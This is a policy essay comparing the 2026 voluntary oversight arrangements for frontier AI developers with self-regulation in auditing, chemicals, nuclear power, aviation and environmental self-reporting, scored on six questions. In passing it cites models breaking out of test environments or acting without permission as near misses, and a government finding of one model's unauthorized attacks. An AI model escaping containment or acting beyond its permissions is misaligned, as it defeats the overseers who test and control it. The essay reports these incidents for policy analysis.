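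Before 2002 the American accounting profession largely regulated itself. A company's managers usually chose its auditor, and the auditor could also sell them advice. Enron, an energy company, paid the firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. An inquiry by Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on transactions with some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide debts and losses. The large audit firms also reviewed each other. Deloitte passed Andersen in a review that came out in January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. That result is a reason to doubt Trump's idea of companies policing each other.

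Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. The act required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and banned audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. Inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, replaced the firms' reviews of each other. Chief executives must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

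| Question | Financial audits before 2002 | Financial audits since 2002 | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Usually the managers | Independent directors | The company, which may leave it to managers |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | The company |
| What is the standard? | Public accounting rules | The same, plus a recognized outside framework for controls | The company's own controls and standards |
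| Who checks the auditor? | Other audit firms | A board that Congress created | Nobody in particular |
| Who reads the report? | Anyone | Anyone | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad report? | Trouble with investors and regulators | The same, with more personal liability for executives | The board should see that the company makes repairs |

Before the 2002 reforms, Enron's investors could read the auditor's opinion, and Andersen had public accounting rules to apply. In both respects, the accord gives outsiders less. It improves on the old system by putting a board committee above the auditor from the start, although many companies, including Enron, already had audit committees before 2002.

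Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the company still pays its auditor, but Congress tried to make the payment matter less by changing who hires the firm, what else the firm may sell and who inspects its work. Even so, in 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in about 46 percent of the audits reviewed, though the inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits. The public could read those findings, whereas nobody has the job of inspecting the work of AI auditors.

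Auditors also need reliable records. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached, and Congress responded with prison sentences of up to 20 years for destroying records to obstruct an investigation. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that even under the proposed FRONTIER Act, oversight would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An auditor can test the current version of a model, but needs unaltered logs to learn what the company knew when it released the previous one.

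Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the SI Force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton, now the director of national intelligence, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and so supervised both the audit oversight board and a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. Those bodies operate under statutes that let the commission approve their rules. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the SI Force has no statutory authority, so a body that answered only to the task force would be closer to the accountants' arrangement before 2002.

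### Advice from audit firms

Several of the people asking for stricter rules on auditors would profit from them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as Fortune disclosed above her article. An auditor at A-LIGN, a similar firm, asked for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Duggan is a partner at Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest audit firms.

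Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and outside review of assessors' quality. She suggests accreditation "where appropriate". Schellman is already accredited, so a rule requiring accreditation would place little burden on the firm and keep some competitors out. Stigler's theory of regulation would predict such a request. The organizations best at testing AI models are often small research groups that have never audited a company, and a rule written for accountants might exclude them.

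Whatever her motives, anyone can test her criticism of the accord by checking whether its two pages define independence. Some of her proposals would also cost audit firms money. A firm barred from assessing controls it had helped design would have to choose between selling advice and selling audits, as accountants had to after 2002. She concedes that assurance specialists cannot do the job alone. They know how to examine management and evidence, but someone else has to understand how a model behaves and how people attack it.

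The American accountants' institute and AIUC, an organization that certifies AI agents, already offer a product that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly checks suit fast-changing products better than yearly audits do, but Illinois will make yearly audits a legal duty.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to answer questions candidly. On 9 October 2026, ten days after its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the two sides have given different reasons for the firings.

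OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

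Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose something that company policy forbids. A company can also enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. The published accounts do not settle the matter. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what the policy allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases before.

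Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees now have reason to check with a lawyer before answering an outside evaluator's questions. A company has legitimate secrets, including the weights and methods that thieves most want, so it can't let its staff tell an evaluator anything they like. But if managers decide after the fact which answers were acceptable, employees will tend to tell the evaluator less than it needs to know.

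Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with a similar problem by requiring audit committees to accept anonymous accounting complaints and by protecting employees of listed companies who report fraud. The accord's signatories could adopt similar rules without waiting for Congress. Their agreements with auditors could list what staff may disclose, and the board committee, rather than managers, could rule on disputes. California already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, although that protection might not cover conversations with a private evaluator.

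### The case for promises and the case against

Supporters of the accord think that legislation would be slow and soon out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force, and that agreement on new ones was hard to reach. The accord, by contrast, was agreed over one lunch at the White House. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety methods. If nobody yet knows the best way to control a model, a law that required one method could stop companies from finding a better one.

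This is a good argument against detailed statutes, but a weaker one against the high-level requirements that Schuett and colleagues favor. Johnson's point about consensus is harder to answer. Trump opposed new legislation and Congress was divided, so the realistic alternative to the accord in September 2026 was probably no federal commitment at all. Zuckerberg defended the accord in similar terms, telling reporters that "this is a start".

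Trump argued that outsiders would find it "very hard" to get into such complex models. Government testers have found flaws in them, which suggests that it is not as hard as he claimed, and the models' complexity is a better reason to pay for skilled inspectors than to do without them.

Critics mostly doubt the companies' incentives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and worried that the leading companies' aims might not match the public's interest. The Straits Times reported that 73 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll shows that the companies lack public trust, but it can't establish whether that distrust is justified.

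The same report noted that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A promise is weaker if the person who receives it is unwilling to complain when someone breaks it, and a president who has taken large donations from a signatory may be slow to complain. The gift isn't evidence that the White House went easy on the signatories, and a company that gave nothing got the same terms on paper.

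Rugaber and colleagues also observed that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what is in the accord. Wang and colleagues had found the same problem with the 2023 commitments, and recommended that future ones be precise, aimed at the right companies, and open to public verification. The accord is better aimed than its predecessor, since it covers companies that train or deploy frontier models, and the December deadlines made it more precise, but it still lacks any means of public verification. Wang and colleagues also suggested that signatories report publicly on what they had done to keep a promise six months after making it. For the accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027, by which time each company should have had an auditor for three months.

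## What other industries' records show

The accord's auditors and board committees have produced no results yet, and it will probably take years to tell whether they make AI models safer. Other industries, including financial auditing, have had similar arrangements for decades. Chemical companies adopted a common safety code, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, Boeing's engineers certify parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf, and polluters report their own violations. The evidence on how well these arrangements work ranges from comparisons of thousands of plants to two plane crashes.

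### Responsible Care and chemical pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls in the following years showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careless companies harmed careful ones too. In October 1989 the industry's American association made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

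The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), noted that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, which had never expelled a member for falling short.

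American plants have to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could check what members did. They studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Only 130 to 160 companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

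Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Members improved more slowly relative to similar companies, though the gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation between companies from year to year.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. This could bias the comparison in either direction, since a dirty plant may have cheap improvements left to make or may be dirty because it is hard to clean up. King and Lenox therefore also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. Companies still did slightly worse as members, but the difference could have been chance, partly because few companies changed status. King and Lenox were more confident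 that the program had not helped than that it had done harm.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) accounts for differences between companies that join and those that don't by using factors that make a company likelier to join without affecting the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it is already doing part of the work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4 percent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel more than three years of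 progress.

That estimate is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found that the program's effect on pollution per employee was anywhere from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The method also assumes that what Dow learns at a plant in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to reduce pollution at one in Louisiana. That is a strong assumption, because a company can move its engineers between plants. The safest reading is that nobody has found that the program reduced pollution.

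The program may have done better on accidents, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Estimates for the same industry and years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on how they correct for which companies joined. The larger figure would be a 69 percent reduction. Members had a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors.

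From 2005 the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors, the reform many critics wanted. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs often use third parties to check compliance. He also wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". Later studies were less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

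Because the rule changed for all members on a known date, both groups could compare members and non-members before and after the change. One likely reason for the disappointing result is that certifiers mostly check whether a company has a system for managing its risks, not how much it emits. The accord's auditors could have the same limitation.

### Nuclear plants and the regulator behind INPO

Defenders of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The utilities fund it, and no law requires them to belong.

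About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews and compare their work with INPO's written criteria. At the end they present their findings to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive, and the plant gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, so a poor rating embarrasses them in front of their peers. In 2010 the program covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

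Nuclear plants face pressure from the federal regulator as well as from embarrassment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

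Utilities also have money at stake in each other's conduct. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the NRC, called this a "suicide pact" and wrote that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A blog is weak evidence, but insurers would have good reason to insist on membership, since the utilities own the industry's main property insurer.

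By the industry's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in 1990. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members for comparison, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted in other concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits a strong independent regulator, as well as INPO and the utilities' own safety culture, for the improvement of the previous 20 years. Its credit to the regulator is useful evidence because a trade association has little reason to flatter its regulator.

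INPO and the NRC have also missed the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of metal lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up for years while both bodies were reviewing the plant.

The regulator also makes INPO's secrecy less harmful to the public. The NRC posts a quarterly performance summary for every reactor, according to its *Plant Summaries*, so outsiders can follow a plant's performance without seeing INPO's ratings. But this oversight could weaken. A 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", and NRC staff have since proposed changes to inspections partly in response. If federal inspections became much lighter, they would test how well INPO works without a strong regulator.

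### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has had an in-house unit for this. Boeing chose, paid and managed the engineers who acted for the FAA. Under the older system, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and they reported to it. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and an FAA office of about 40 people supervised them.

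Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Several bodies investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft, including the House Transportation Committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities from ten countries and regions.

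The inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and 79 of 91 by the end. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, long enough to lose the aircraft. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result, and none of them passed it on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

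Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had full power to ground the plane but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A dishonest company can mislead even a regulator that does all its own testing.

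Accident investigators can reconstruct who knew what, which a statistical comparison of plants cannot do. But they start from a disaster, so they can't say how often the same system works. No American airliner crash killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA relied on delegation throughout. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that delegation was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system that December. But it required the FAA to approve the individual engineers, made manufacturers disclose information about safety-critical systems, and banned them from pressuring employees who act for the agency.

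### Companies that report their own violations

Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived most of the fine for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and repairs the damage. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies that commit to policing themselves in this way actually improve. They looked at compliance and its results in a sample of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

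Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' good intentions but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

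The finding about threats is compatible with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which the threat of a law leads a company to negotiate. Their model mainly explains why a company accepts an agreement, while Short and Toffel studied what it does afterwards. A manager who signs only to avoid punishment may do the minimum once the danger has passed. Close inspection makes it harder to get away with doing the minimum, whatever the manager's motives.

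Selection also affects this evidence, because companies decide whether to report, and those that do may have been improving already. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), another article on the same program, found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Self-reporting is therefore a good way to identify careful companies, but this finding doesn't establish that reporting made them careful.

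Companies also choose what to report. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites an analysis by Pfaff and Sanchirico of the cases from 1994 to 1999, showing that more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations were failures of reporting or record-keeping. AI companies could likewise build a reputation for candor by reporting only minor incidents, and an agency wouldn't notice unless it had another way to learn about the serious ones.

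### How well the six answers predict results

The table shows each arrangement's scores on the six-question scale, where 0 means the matter is up to the companies and 2 means it is up to a public body. INPO appears twice, once alone and once with the NRC.

| Arrangement | Standard | Checks | Directs | Learns | Decides | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reduction in pollution found, probably fewer accidents |
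| Responsible Care with certification | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No measurable change |
| INPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never tried |
| INPO and the NRC | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Large improvement, cause unclear |
| Boeing's delegated certification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good general record, two disasters |
| Self-reporting to the EPA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Improvement where inspection was heavy |

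The scores predict results only roughly. Scored on its own, INPO gets the same six zeros as Responsible Care, although its inspections are far more demanding and its members have to answer for each other's accidents. The scale measures what public bodies do, so it misses pressure from insurers and peers. INPO's record makes more sense once the NRC is included, which suggests asking the six questions about everything that constrains a company rather than about one program at a time.

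Boeing is the more troubling case. Its scores are almost the same as those for drug approval, and the FAA made the final decision on whether the aircraft could fly, but the agency lacked information that Boeing's employees had. Under Responsible Care, by contrast, anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but neither the association nor the government punished members for missing the program's aims.

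King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and can punish it. This fits all four cases better than any single score does. The NRC had inspectors in the plants and could shut the plants down, and companies that had promised the EPA they would police themselves did best where inspectors visited often. But with six possible ingredients, several other combinations would fit the four cases equally well, so these cases can't establish a rule.

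On this reading, the US government has split knowledge of AI models and power over them between different offices. The testing center learns a good deal about the models but cannot stop a release. The officials who took Fable 5 off the market had the power to act, but they relied on disputed evidence from outside the testing agreements.

### What carries over to AI

AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals because it has so few frontier developers that their six chief executives can meet in one room and know who is lagging behind. But nuclear utilities were mostly local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a plant in Ohio lost nothing by teaching its methods to one in Georgia. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. King and Lenox named antitrust law as one reason the chemical association avoided imposing penalties, and it could also make the Frontier Model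 Forum hesitate to punish a member.

In 2010 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists three similarities the commission saw between the oil and nuclear industries: the worst company could ruin the reputation of the rest, companies needed the government's permission to operate, and no government body could match their expertise. The first and third probably hold for AI developers, but the second does not, because an American developer needs no license. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, told Claims Journal that any new body would supplement strong federal regulation, but an AI version of INPO would have no such regulation to supplement.

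Congress could imitate Price-Anderson without creating a licensing system by making each frontier developer help pay when another's model causes damage beyond some limit. That would give the companies a stronger reason for "policing each other" than the accord does. It could also make careful companies pay for accidents they could not prevent, and small developers might be unable to afford their share.

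The speed of AI development is a harder problem. Reactors run for decades, so reviews two years apart examine much the same machine. AI developers release several models a year, and UK AISI's first results for Mythos were out of date within a month. Inspecting how a company works, as INPO does, may stay useful for longer than inspecting a particular model, because a company's habits change more slowly than its models. But experience with Responsible Care's certificates suggests that examining management alone may change little.

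AI also has no common safety measure comparable to pounds of toxic emissions. A law made every large plant report the same figures, and only because of this could King and Lenox show that Responsible Care had not reduced pollution. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Test scores for AI models measure particular abilities, and each developer has its own thresholds. Unless signatories and non-signatories report a common measure, researchers won't be able to say whether the accord's signatories are safer.

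A good safety record proves little when the worst harm is rare and very large. Suppose each new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Fifty releases in a row would still pass without one about 60 percent of the time. It would take roughly 300 releases without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent, and by then the models would be quite different. Nuclear regulators deal with this by counting smaller failures that could lead to an accident, such as unplanned shutdowns. The closest equivalents in AI are models that break out of a test environment or act without permission. Under the October 2026 guidance, companies are asked but not required to report such incidents and near misses.

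### Whether the cases suit the conclusion

A skeptic could object that industries can be chosen to support any conclusion about self-regulation. Bhopal and the 737 MAX come to mind because they were disasters, and safe plants and aircraft rarely prompt inquiries. A defender of private standards might start with Underwriters Laboratories, a private organization that has tested the safety of American electrical products for more than a century.

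This is a fair objection to using the Boeing case as evidence of how often delegation fails. It applies less to Responsible Care and the EPA's program. Researchers could study those because the data existed, and they compared companies that took part with companies that did not. The results also don't fit either side's position well. The accident figures for Responsible Care favor self-regulation, while outside certification, which critics had asked for, made no measurable difference. Boeing's aircraft failed under a regulator that had nearly every power critics of the AI companies want the government to have.

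A broader sample shows broadly similar results. Morgenstern and Pizer's *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of studies of voluntary environmental programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, found that most of the programs had real but modest effects. Governments sponsored many of them, which makes them more like the AI testing agreements than Responsible Care is.

Underwriters Laboratories succeeded, but with outside help. Insurers paid for it in its early years, and many local building codes and large retailers now require product testing by a recognized laboratory. A better counterexample would be a program that had no regulator, insurer or major customer behind it and whose members made expensive safety improvements that comparable companies did not. Responsible Care's accident record comes closest, but preventing explosions also saved its members money.

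## Five arrangements classified

Voluntary safety programs in other industries mostly did well where a regulator, an insurer or a large customer backed them. The AI arrangements differ a good deal in their backing. A regulator with strong legal powers backs the EU's code of practice, while the September 2026 accord depends on how much the companies want to please the White House. The table applies the six questions to five arrangements as they stood in early December 2026. As before, 0 means that the matter lies with the company and 2 means that it lies with a public body. A 1 covers cases in between, such as work the two share or checks by an outside firm.

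| Arrangement | Standard | Checks | Directs | Learns | Decides | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| UK AISI's partnerships | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| June 2026 order | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| September 2026 accord | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EU code of practice, with the AI Act behind it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

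### Reasons for the scores

The CAISI agreements score 1 for the standard because the center writes the tests but each developer decides which result would make a model too dangerous to release. Checking scores 1 because the developer tests everything the center has no time for. Direction scores 1 because the developer chooses which models to hand over. Results score 2 because they go to a public body, even though the White House restricts what the center publishes. The decision scores 0 because the center cannot stop a release. Refusal has scored 1 only since June 2026, when the order against Fable 5 gave every developer something to fear. The agreements best fit quasi-regulation, the Australian term for agreements with government that lack legal force.

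UK AISI's partnerships get the same scores on the first five questions for the same reasons, and they are also quasi-regulation. The British institute differs in publishing results for named American models, which the scores don't reflect. Refusal scores 0 because a developer that stopped cooperating would lose nothing that the British government is known to control.

The June 2026 order scores 2 for the standard because officials write the benchmark and set the threshold, though the framework for access would score only 1. Checking scores 1 because the government tests only for hacking and leaves other dangers to the developer. Direction scores 1 because officials choose the tests but a developer can decline the review. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) quotes the order as offering developers "nondisclosure requirements". Who learns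 the result therefore scores 1, because a company may be able to limit what the government publishes. The decision scores 0 because Trump ruled out licensing, and refusal scores 1 for the same reason as under the CAISI agreements. The order is also quasi-regulation, because co-regulation needs a legislative act and an executive order is not one.

The accord scores 0 for the standard because the companies drafted its principles and will write their own controls. Its only point is for checking, because an outside firm does part of it. The company hires that firm and can limit what it examines, so direction scores 0. The audit report goes to a committee of the company's board, which also decides what to do about it, so the accord scores 0 both for who receives the findings and for who acts on them. Refusal scores 0 because the accord has no penalty for staying out. Trump said he would name about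 ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues, but the accord does not entitle any official to see an audit.

Self-regulation is the best name for the accord. Duball called it a "self-regulatory framework", and Londoño (2026) described it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a "self-regulation standard". The accord fits Black's typology less well. It can't be her voluntary kind, because a president took part, and her coerced kind requires a threat of legislation, but Trump opposed legislation. Under the Australian guide, his signature might make the accord quasi-regulation, although government staff do none of the work.

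The EU code is co-regulation. It scores 1 for the standard because the legislature set the aims but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Checking and direction score 1 because companies design and run their own evaluations, although the AI Office can order others. The next score is 2, as it was for drug approval, because companies must report to the Office, although the Act protects trade secrets. The last two scores reflect the Commission's powers to withdraw models and fine developers. The score for refusal is based on the consequences of breaking the Act. Refusing to sign the code would score 1, because it only makes compliance harder to show.

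### Changing the rule

Turning scores into labels requires cutoffs. Suppose a total in the lowest third of the possible range counts as self-regulation, one in the highest third counts as public oversight, and anything else is in between. On a plain sum, totals from 0 to 4 then count as self-regulation and totals from 9 to 12 as public oversight.

A stricter rule uses only the lowest answer, where 0 means self-regulation, 1 in between and 2 public oversight. A third rule doubles the weight of sanctions by counting the last two questions twice. This raises the maximum to 16, with scores of 0 to 5 classed as self-regulation and 11 to 16 as public oversight.

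| Arrangement | Plain sum | Lowest answer | Sanctions doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | 6, in between | 0, self-regulation | 7, in between |
| UK AISI's partnerships | 5, in between | 0, self-regulation | 5, self-regulation |
| June 2026 order | 6, in between | 0, self-regulation | 7, in between |
| September 2026 accord | 1, self-regulation | 0, self-regulation | 1, self-regulation |
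| EU code of practice | 9, public oversight | 1, in between | 13, public oversight |

Only the accord gets the same label under all three rules. It would keep that label even if its refusal score were raised to 1 on the theory that the White House would punish a company that broke its word. The EU code's label varies by rule but is never self-regulation. If refusal meant only declining to sign the code, the code's plain sum would drop to 8, which is in between, but the rule that doubles sanctions would still give it 11, which is public oversight.

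The labels for the three testing arrangements are much less stable. UK AISI's partnerships become self-regulation if sanctions count double, though one more point would keep them in between. The two American arrangements avoid this only because they score 1 for refusal, so their label depends largely on whether an unwritten threat counts. A lawyer who considered only what the texts require would score refusal 0, giving both a doubled total of 5, the same as the British partnerships. If that lawyer also scored the June order by its framework instead of its benchmark, the order's plain sum would be 4, and it would be self-regulation under every rule.

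The lowest-answer rule is too strict to be much use for sorting. It would put drug approval in between, because manufacturers run their own trials. It also gives UK AISI's partnerships the same result as the accord, although government staff test models only under the partnerships. But the rule does help identify the weakest point, which is who decides on release. All four arrangements without a statute score 0 there.

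It is fairly safe to say that the accord is self-regulation and the EU code is not. In the other three arrangements, public employees test the models and the companies formally decide what to release, and this description is more reliable than any label.

### Four views of the label

Some critics think a scheme companies can decline leaves the companies in charge, whoever runs the tests. When Trump signed the June order, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Neither is quoted as calling it self-regulation, but both judge the scheme mainly by what happens to a company that refuses. Steinhauser's group wanted Congress to make the review mandatory, and Sanders also called on Congress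 to act.

Others who commented that day disagreed about how much the word "voluntary" mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom of California thought the order was far weaker than his state's approach but took it as an admission that AI "shouldn't regulate itself". He evidently did not equate voluntary review with self-regulation. Kevin Kong, who runs the technology company Everstar, preferred a voluntary scheme and expected most developers to join, though he told Burg and Worcester he had not yet read the whole order.

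Ball offers a more general reply to Steinhauser and Sanders. He argues that governing often works through incentives, such as legal protection or easier access to a market, and often without banning anything. On this view, a company can be free to decline a scheme and still be governed by it. The strength of this reply depends on the size of the incentive. Ball's own proposal offers a large one, protection from lawsuits, but UK AISI can offer developers little except useful test results.

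People who call these schemes public oversight usually point out that the government does the checking. Rishi Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework, and the Commerce Department called its center's tests "government evaluation". The law firm Crowell & Moring argued in a note to clients, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the June order, though "formally voluntary", went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

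Crowell & Moring compared Trump's order with President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded. Biden's order required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not encourage them to share the models themselves. Developers therefore had less freedom to refuse under Biden's order, while Trump's does more to help the government check models. Anyone who considers Trump's order the bigger intervention is giving more weight to checking. The firm noted that Trump's order does not give the government the power to control releases.

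The question about checking is not enough on its own to classify the arrangements, because all five score 1 on it. This is partly because the scale gives a hired auditor and a government laboratory the same score if each does only part of the work. Government testers can also do excellent work without changing what happens next. UK AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks more than three weeks after the model went on sale.

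The Center for American Progress thinks the word "voluntary" is misleading. It called the administration's approach a "de facto licensing system", citing OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its view is plausible because the government is also a large customer and can punish a company in ways unrelated to the testing agreements. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

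Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried about such pressure before the Fable order. He welcomed the June order's voluntary terms but thought it too vague about how officials would choose covered models and trusted partners. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, he warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department acted against a company in conflict with the administration, though it used export law and cited a security weakness. The episode is close to what Londoño feared, but it doesn't prove him right.

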